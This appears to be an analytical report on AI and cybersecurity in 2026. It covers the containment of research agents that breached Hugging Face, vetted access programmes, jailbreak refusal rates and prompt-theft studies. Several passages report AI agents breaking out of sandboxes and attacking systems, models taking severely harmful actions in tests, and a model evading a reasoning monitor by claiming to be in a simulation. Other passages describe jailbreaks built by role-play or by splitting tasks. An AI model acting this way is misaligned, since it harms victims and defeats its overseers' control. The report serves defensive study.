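OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and removed the software server from its research sandboxes. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It now requires high-risk tests to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and alert staff, who are expected to pause a run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

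OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the alarm in June also worked. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change, because staff can no longer leave a suspicious run going while they are unsure.

Irregular disabled the faulty scenario and says it is expanding human review of its tests. AISI ended the tests it was running when it discovered the problem. Anthropic set security requirements for contractors that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also added live monitors that can block an action. In trials, they reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A second kind of monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

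The newer models still need containment. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

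## Deciding who may use a dangerous model

After testing a dangerous model, a developer has to decide who may use it. It can publish the weights, sell hosted access to everyone, or start with a few selected users. If it keeps the model hosted, it can also check who the users are, watch what they do and cut them off. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each made these choices for a model whose hacking ability worried them, and they set quite different rules.

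### Judging the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at this level.

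Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it built a chain of exploits that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. These examples cover far fewer than the "many" systems in the first condition, so the rating relied partly on judgement.

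OpenAI made that judgement about its own product, and its incentives were mixed. A Critical rating obliges the company to add safeguards and delay sales, but it also advertises how capable the model is. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called Anthropic's promotion of its Mythos model "fear-based marketing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

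Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's evidence. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers of both programs have since fixed these two flaws, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real.

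### Two kinds of staged release

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations.

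The delay was meant to let defenders find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It lasted about four months. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out in August and nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. By then, many more attackers could exploit a flaw that a partner had found but not repaired.

OpenAI restricted some uses of Astra rather than access to the whole model. Organisations in Daybreak, its programme for security defenders, would get Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, while everyone else got the same model with refusals and filters.

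The two restrictions fail in different ways. An outsider needs somebody's account to use Mythos Preview, but can subscribe to Astra and then needs a jailbreak to use its hacking ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is probably for the model alone, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests leave out the surrounding filters. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once, and the filters would then have to stop the output. OpenAI allows for persistence in another test, in which Astra fails if any of a series of attempts succeeds.

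### Checking the applicants

Both companies now run approval programmes for security work. Approved users get fewer refusals, though some safeguards remain.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
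| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, reviewing code |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and research into flaws |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to provide a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

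These checks would probably stop an impatient criminal, but a state intelligence service could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. Applicants for the higher tiers must also attest that they carry out background checks and control their devices, but attesting to this doesn't prove that they do. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, spies or police.

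A hospital operator could therefore be at a disadvantage because of the country it works in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. The companies can also change the terms of access. On 1 September OpenAI said access to Astra for advanced security work would expand through Daybreak Blue. Under rules OpenAI published later, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval. Individuals cannot normally get Red, so most independent researchers must use Astra with its standard safeguards.

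### Watching a million accounts

Most users never apply for special access, so a host also has to look for misuse among its ordinary accounts. Suppose 100 of its 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter catches 95 malicious accounts and misses 5, and it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent accounts. Just under 1% of its 10,094 flags are correct.

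Catching more attackers would hardly improve that proportion. If the filter caught 99 of the 100, still only about 1% of its alarms would point to a real attacker. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the proportion to 8.7%. Human reviewers could check each alarm, but at the 1% rate and 15 minutes an alarm, they would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

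The host could run a second filter on the flagged accounts. If it had the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 90 attackers and 100 innocent users would still be flagged, so nearly half of the alarms would be correct. But the two filters might share a weakness, in which case their mistakes would not be independent.

The first filter is more useful inside an approval programme. Suppose that 50 of the 100 attackers get into a programme with 9,950 honest members. The filter would catch 47 or 48 of the attackers and flag about 100 honest members, so roughly a third of its alarms would be right. A reviewer could reasonably investigate every alarm. Monitoring also matters more inside the programme, because approved attackers face fewer refusals. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although it exempts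 some organisations.

Outside such a programme, closing every flagged account would lock out about a hundred innocent users for each attacker. OpenAI has instead trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts flagged as potentially high risk, so an innocent user loses some answers but keeps the account. The company also warns that its monitoring may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

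### Attackers on ordinary accounts

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic investigated for about ten days and closed the attackers' accounts as it found them. In November it reported that a few of the break-ins had succeeded and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work.

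Anthropic is the main source for this account, including the link to China. If the account is right, staged release of newer models would not have prevented the campaign, because the attackers used a product already on general sale. An approval programme might have helped a little more, because people who claim to test other companies' defences would have to prove that they do. But that works only if the ordinary version of the model refuses the same tasks when they are split into small pieces.

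### Outsiders inside Project Glasswing

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who relays the report. Hackers had taken details of Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models, and the group used those details to guess where the model was hosted. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and live demonstrations.

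Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, but its statement did not confirm the access. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but still had access when Bloomberg published the story, about two weeks after the launch. Anthropic could have cut the group off at any time if it had known about the access.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each person had only a 0.1% chance of passing on access, the chance that at least one of 2,000 people did so would be 86%.

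Anthropic now allows at most 75 approved users per organisation for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. At the same invented rate, the chance of a leak from an organisation with 25 users is about 2.5%. With 100 such organisations, the chance of at least one leak rises to 92%, so the limit helps less as the programme grows. Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have broken in goes too far, because a chat group with a contractor among its members could have had an advantage that a foreign state lacked.

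### When safeguards stop defenders

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to use hosted models to analyse the attack. The hosts' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of the attackers' commands and code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. That also kept the attackers' data, and the login details in it, inside the company.

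Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, so the attackers were working under looser limits than the defenders.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it benefits if others conclude that defenders need them. But other defenders had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were getting frequent refusals from frontier models. When OpenAI introduced its Blue and Red tiers in August, it listed incident response among the uses of Blue.

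That only helps an organisation that already has approval when an attack starts. The agents spread through Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours, while Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. It aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says those decisions are currently taking longer.

Even an approved defender can lose access to a hosted model through no fault of its own. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, export controls forced the company to make Mythos 5 unavailable, and it later restored the model to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an attack. That seems sensible for an organisation that can afford the hardware, even if Hugging Face has an interest in recommending it.

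### Publishing a weaker model, or none

A developer of open-weight models gives up most of these controls when it publishes a model's weights. Before then, it can withhold the weights or try to make them less dangerous. Chinese companies did both in the autumn of 2026, when their government was proposing export limits on AI tools for hacking.

Alibaba has not released the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, so defenders cannot run the full model on their own computers the way Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2.

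Moonshot chose to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber skills by removing cyber-related material from its training data and exercises, while keeping its general programming skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the result.

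If the scores are right, the filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That might disrupt a long attack in which every step has to succeed. But the model still passed about four fifths of the test and did better than its predecessor. So Moonshot published plans for a model that was less dangerous than it would have been without the filtering, but more dangerous than its last one.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In Toner's terms, this is a frontier target rather than a fixed-capability one, so the limit will rise whenever another company builds a better model. Moonshot could withhold an ability this year and find it acceptable to release next year, even if hospitals and power companies were no better defended.

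### Whether removed abilities stay removed

Filtering the training data has an advantage over "unlearning", which tries to make a finished model forget, because knowledge that a model never learned can't be hidden in it and recovered later. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning often hides dangerous knowledge without removing it. A small amount of further training can bring the knowledge back, even if the new training material is unrelated.

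But a user may be able to supply what is missing, because a model that can search the internet or read long documents can use information that its developer kept out of training. Tse and colleagues also note that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. This is a particular problem for hacking, because a model needs much the same skills to write good software. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. Moonshot deliberately kept its model's coding skills, which may be why the filtering lowered the model's score by only 9.5 points.

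A well-funded group might also train the ability back in, since post-training alone made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2 at developing attack code. A small gang would probably find this much harder, because it lacks the staff and computers of a developer like Z.AI.

Moonshot's test compares two models as it built them, so it doesn't show how long the reduction would last. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers measure what a capable group could get a model to do after modifying its weights. An outside laboratory could do this for Kimi K3.1 Pro by retraining copies under controlled conditions with different budgets and recording how much of the 9.5-point loss each recovers. If a few thousand dollars recovered most of it, the filtering would deter only casual users. If recovery took millions, the filtering would keep the ability from most criminals for some time, though not from a state.

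### Weighing exposure against resilience

Tse and colleagues proposed a framework for deciding when open release is acceptable, which the research group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published in November 2026. In this framework, a model's exposure depends on where people will run it, who might misuse it, and what its weights make possible. The framework weighs that exposure against resilience, which includes a society's cyber defences and its checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A release is no longer acceptable when the exposure exceeds what that resilience can absorb.

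A model may be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable once defences improve. An open model should face a stricter limit than a hosted one with the same abilities, because only a host can exclude users.

The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, for example by giving approved researchers access first, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only the rest of society can respond.

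The four factors have no common scale and the framework gives no formula for combining them, so two developers could study the same model and put it in different zones. The developer that wants to publish a model also decides whether to release it. The framework does draw on a companion document for specific red lines, which leaves somewhat less room for convenient judgements about the worst cases.

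Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights are available to every society at once. Resilience also varies within a society, and a large bank might withstand attacks that would close a clinic with no security staff. The framework does not specify whether a developer should judge a release by the least prepared country or by an average. Under the first standard, the developer could publish very little, and under the second, it would knowingly expose the countries below the average.

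It also asks developers to compare a new model with tools people can already get. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, because a model that adds nothing new does little extra harm. But ten releases that each add 5% to the risk would together raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases build up, and they tell developers to review the total periodically.

Their example of a well-staged release is GLM-5.3. Z.AI made the model and also helped choose it as the example. Z.AI first let approved security partners test the model, then widened access and offered it through an API, and published the weights last. According to Ding and Anderson, it also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publication. These steps gave defenders some extra time, but the published model was still the most capable open model for cyber tasks that CAISI had tested.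 How much the delay helped therefore depended on how many of the warned organisations fixed their systems before the weights came out.

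## Organisations that adopt AI quickly and repair their systems slowly

Many firms, hospitals and agencies take weeks to patch a software flaw after someone warns them about it. They are also adopting AI tools, which add more accounts, keys and suppliers to secure.

### Tools that nobody oversees

Suppose a hospital clerk signs up for a chatbot to summarise letters, and a programmer there connects a coding agent to the booking system. The clerk's account now holds patient data. The agent needs an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use another company's service, and anyone who copies the key can use it too. If neither employee tells the security staff, they won't know to cancel the account or the key.

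Security staff call unapproved use "shadow AI". Darktrace's *5 ways ai is changing traditional security models according to modern cisos* reports that 76% of organisations call it a problem. Darktrace sells software that detects unusual network activity, so it benefits from this concern. The figure also doesn't measure how many employees use unapproved tools, and an organisation can hardly count users it doesn't know about. A ban would not remove all the exposure, because suppliers keep adding AI features to software the organisation already has.

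Approved tools carry risks too. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies that deploy agents therefore make society more vulnerable, even if they never train a model.

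### Two million prompts with bait in them

An organisation that wants to use an open-weight model often rents it from an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. It may reach the provider through a router such as OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers through one API. Every company that handles the request can see the whole prompt and answer.

To test what happens to those prompts, the security company Dragos sent about two million of them to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own web link and fake credentials. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that the Amazon cloud keys among these credentials were real but opened empty accounts that logged every action. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so when somebody used it, Dragos knew which prompt that person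 had read and which model, router and privacy setting were involved.

Intruders stole prompts from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest theft began in mid-July. In the largest, the thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred keys. The provider had rejected some of them before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. In the other two thefts, some of the prompts carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which asks the provider not to store them but doesn't stop an intruder from copying them as they arrive.

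The thief tried some of the keys within hours and attempted to create new keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Stolen keys are a problem for the approval programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run, because a developer can check the identity of the customer who opens an account, but a thief who has that customer's key never has to apply.

Other people read the prompts without breaking into any systems. Sellers on an inference marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and kept what customers sent. One seller, using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the prompts whose privacy settings forbade data retention.

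Some of this may have a fairly innocent explanation. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax blamed its security monitoring, which had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and opened some automatically. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt to the unnamed laboratory, somebody posted the link in it to a workplace chat, where people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, and concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the prompt. The link could also have come from a log like MiniMax's, so somebody must have kept the link, but perhaps not the whole prompt.

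Dragos sells security products, so it gains customers when companies worry about theft, but its evidence is still good because nobody could have used the secrets without seeing them. The study does not measure the proportion of providers that leak, because Dragos chose which services to test. The count of three is a minimum, since a thief who copied a prompt and ignored the bait would not have been detected.

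### What OpenRouter and its providers admitted

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) partly confirms the findings. On 22 November the company announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Some of those withdrawals were precautions, so the figure doesn't show how many endpoints leaked data. OpenRouter also said that nobody had breached its own systems. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Dragos's results don't contradict it.

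OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but OpenRouter lists those companies only as having published incident notices. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a login for a code repository, which an outsider used to download stored prompts from June and July. Phala said an attacker had taken over a server that handled requests from OpenRouter. Novita said it had misconfigured its routing and sent some customers' requests to MiniMax for more than five months.

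Together AI's case is the closest to the hospital example. The company, which sells AI services, adopted an AI tool for its own programmers, and the tool leaked a key.

### Symantec's decoy server

Some organisations run AI models on their own servers and leave those servers open to the internet by mistake. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like such a server. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find usable models, try stolen API keys or find exposed configuration files.

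One group sent the decoy the complete instructions for an attack agent. The agent was to use the stranger's model to scan for new targets, break into common web software, steal databases and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking permission. The instructions included a jailbreak that described reading secret keys as ordinary development work. Running the agent on somebody else's model saves the attackers money, keeps them anonymous and means they have no account that a developer could close.

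Symantec recorded the instructions but did not run them, so nobody learned whether the agent would have worked. The 127,000 requests are not a count of attacks, and some may have come from researchers who scan the internet for exposed servers. Although Symantec sells protection against such attacks, its researchers say that the individual techniques were not new and that the danger is in combining them, which lets a less skilled operator run a broad campaign.

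### From discovery to installation

Removing a software flaw takes several steps after someone finds it. The researcher who found it usually tells the software's maintainers in private. The maintainers write a patch and may share it early with companies that package the software for others. On an agreed day, they publish the patch and a description of the flaw. Each organisation that uses the software then has to find out which of its machines are affected, test the patch, install it and often restart a system that people are using.

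Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what the maintainers changed. AI models make that comparison faster. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported in July that organisations may have only hours to install a patch, instead of the days or weeks they used to have.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *R* be the mean number of days until an organisation repairs a flaw, and *A* the mean number of days until somebody attacks it. Suppose both times are exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of the event happening tomorrow stays the same however long everyone has already waited. Attacks then arrive at a rate of 1/*A* a day and repairs at 1/*R*, and the chance that the attack comes first is:

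(1/*A*) / (1/*A* + 1/*R*) = *R* / (*R* + *A*)

| Case | Mean time to repair | Mean time to attack | Chance of attack before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 days | 30 days | 67% |
| Faster attackers | 60 days | 3 days | 95% |
| Faster repair as well | 10 days | 3 days | 77% |
| Rough figures for 2026 | 30 days | 1 day | 97% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters. If attackers become ten times faster, the organisation has to repair its systems ten times faster too, in six days, to get back to 67%.

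The first three rows are illustrations. The attack time in the last row comes from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how soon attackers use newly disclosed flaws. The mean time fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than one day in 2026, according to Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink* (2026).

The repair time is an estimate based on a flaw in the programming language PHP, for which a patch was released on 21 October 2026. About two weeks later, roughly 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable, according to figures from the scanning company Censys reported in @IT's *PHPの重大脆弱性「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). If all 46 million started out vulnerable and owners repaired the same share of the remaining vulnerable servers each day, the mean repair time would be 14 / ln(46/29), or about 30 days. The true figure could be somewhat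 shorter, because scanners often rely on version numbers and some suppliers fix old versions without changing the number.

A 97% chance of attack greatly overstates the risk to an ordinary server. The Zero Day Clock measures the time to the first confirmed attack anywhere in the world, and a particular clinic may be attacked much later. Its average also leaves out flaws that nobody ever attacks. The figure is more accurate for a well-known bank than for a village library.

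In other cases the model is too optimistic, because it leaves out attacks that begin before disclosure. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* cites VulnCheck's finding that 32.1% of the exploited flaws the company recorded in the first half of 2025 showed signs of attack on or before the day they were published. Faster patching could not have prevented those first attacks.

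### Black October

In October 2026, so many serious flaws became public that people on Reddit and other forums began calling the month "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed up on five of the disclosures.

| Software or company | Problem | Repaired or blocked | Known consequences by early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | Two flaws that let outsiders run code on web servers | 21 October | Attackers took over 24 firewalls and a management server |
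| Brotli, Google's decoder for compressed data | A memory flaw | 21 October | US officials list it as exploited, with few public details |
| Plex Media Server | Four flaws that attackers can combine | Early August | Intruders installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| GitLab, a tool for software developers | A flaw of the highest severity | 21 October | No public reports of exploitation |
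| eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for websites | Eight weak private keys | 17 October | No confirmed misuse |

Plex is the clearest case of slow repair. The patch had been available to its users for more than two months when US officials confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws.

The PHP flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm because about 70% of websites use the language. When PHP runs out of memory, it stops mid-task, sometimes leaving a piece of data half built. Its clean-up code then treats that data as complete. An attacker who carefully arranges the leftover bytes can then run commands of their choice on the server without logging in.

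AI's part in finding the PHP attack is well established. Sundararajan's *Black October* says that people raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004, but researchers could not make one work. In August 2026 the security firm Calif, using OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz, using its own, each found a way. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the maintainers had known of the underlying fault for two years but had not seen it as urgent. Calif and Wiz therefore used AI to turn a known weakness into a usable attack, which is also how Wiz's researchers describe it.

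The evidence that AI helped find the other flaws is weaker. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, eMudhra said that someone had "possibly" used AI to find its weak keys, and AI probably helped to uncover the GitLab flaw. The eMudhra keys should have been 116 digits long, but none had more than three digits and one was the number 4, so finding them should not have required a frontier model.

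### How the PHP repair went wrong

According to the PHP Foundation's timeline, reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the PHP project had planned to publish its patch on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, and the project brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The next morning the security company Chainguard, which had received the patch in confidence, released software containing it more than six hours before the agreed time, so attackers could study the fix before most defenders could install it.

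Each of these organisations was trying to improve security. Their mistakes took away some of the time that secrecy was supposed to give defenders, though perhaps not much. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to use the flaw on 17 October, and nobody knows how the attacker learned of it so early. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* cites a finding that three separate teams had discovered the flaws within about five weeks. Defenders did this with commercial models, so a well-equipped attacker probably could have too. A shorter period of secrecy may therefore be safer when AI makes it likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

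Governments told organisations to install the patch immediately or consider disconnecting their systems, and several European government websites went offline. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, blocked the known forms of the attack for all its customers, including non-paying ones.

The hosting company Webglobe told Lupa.cz that it updated the supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours. Older versions took until that evening, and the oldest took another day because Webglobe had to write the patches itself. A good team with central control can repair its systems very quickly. But Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported, and few of their owners could write a patch.

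### Less damage than people feared

Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to use the PHP flaws. Webglobe saw thousands of suspicious requests but found that most were scans for vulnerable servers and none matched the known method of attack. Webglobe's account is fairly credible, because a hosting company could have advertised that it had fought off thousands of attacks.

The first confirmed break-in, on 24 October, was of a researcher's decoy with a setup that made the attack easier. Two days later the company Dream reported a real campaign. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over 24 firewalls and a management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and had stolen passwords and private keys. Dream saw signs of AI-assisted tools but has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026)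 reports that Palo Alto Networks' research unit withdrew its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government body.

Twenty-five confirmed victims among tens of millions of vulnerable machines is a very small number, even allowing for unnoticed break-ins. The main reason seems to be that PHP's memory layout varies from one server to the next, so an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target.

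That protection may not last. Hacktron, a security vendor, found in its own test that frontier models could adapt the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open-weight models it tried could not. If the result is right, and open models stay four to seven months behind, then by about spring 2027 anyone may be able to download a model that can do this. At a steady repair rate, little more than 100,000 of the 46 million servers would still be vulnerable after six months. The real number will probably be much larger, because many of the owners who have not yet acted never will.

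Other attacks that month did more harm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* describes a criminal who reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and another who used an AI tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The thief in Dragos's study also used ARTEX to check that stolen keys still worked.

### The case that AI helps defenders more

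A software company can examine its own code before anyone else sees it, and one patch can protect every customer who installs it. An attacker has to find a flaw the company has missed. If AI lets companies remove flaws faster than programmers create them, attackers should eventually run short of flaws to exploit.

Several programmes support this argument. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026), Microsoft released patches for 1,411 flaws on 13 October, more than in all of 2025, largely because it now uses AI to find and fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners were already finding thousands of flaws. Anthropic has since used its models for formal verification, in which a computer proves mathematically whether a program meets its requirements. It checked more than 100 open-source libraries this way and found errors that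 trillions of ordinary test runs had missed.

PHP2Shell also supports the defenders' case. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme helped to find the flaws and led the team that wrote the fixes. If criminals had found the flaws first, nobody would have had a patch to install on 21 October.

But all these results measure flaws found or fixed rather than attacks prevented, and the companies reporting them sell the models. A better measure would compare break-ins at organisations that installed the patches promptly with break-ins at similar organisations that did not.

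Finding more flaws also shifts work to people who have not become any faster. PHP had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors in 2026, although its foundation received a grant in May for a new security team (The PHP Foundation, 2026). In a survey by the company Socura, 22% of British heads of information security admitted they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Microsoft's monthly patch day. An organisation can install most of Microsoft's patches for the 1,411 flaws together, but it still has to decide what to test first. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that Microsoft is trying out groups of related patches to help with this, and that US agencies had three days to deal with the one flaw that attackers were already using.

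Installing every update immediately is also dangerous. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes how attackers altered files on the update servers of the backup program AOMEI Backupper to deliver malware between April and July. On 21 October someone compromised a version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models, and its maintainers quarantined it within hours. A firm that waited a day before updating LiteLLM would have avoided the compromised version, although the same delay in repairing PHP was risky.

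### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some machines will never get a patch because their manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting them, or because they have no way to receive an update. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports a warning from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that such equipment in essential services could lead to more outages. For these machines, *R* in the repair model is infinite, so the chance of an attack before repair is 100% whatever the value of *A*, although the attack might take decades to come.

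In October, attackers disrupted refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, and nobody has publicly confirmed whether they used AI. Researchers at Claroty, which sells security for such equipment, then built working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes with about $6 of AI use. AI that finds flaws does little to protect a supermarket whose refrigerators cannot be updated, but it still makes them cheaper to attack.

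The owner's remaining options are to replace the equipment, switch it off or keep attackers from reaching it. The NSA recommended replacing or switching off web services that run on unsupported versions of PHP. A hospital can rarely switch off a cooling system, and replacing one could take years, so it will usually have to put the system behind a firewall. The firewall then needs prompt repair as well. All 24 firewalls that Dream found had a flaw for which a patch was already available or about to be released. Palo Alto Networks, which made them, has since told customers to stop exposing the firewalls' management pages to the internet.

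## Suppliers and laboratories as a barrier to biological weapons

Unlike a network intruder, someone who wants to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may spend weeks or months on work that often fails. Companies and laboratories control much of what that person needs, and they can refuse to supply it.

### What stands between advice and a weapon

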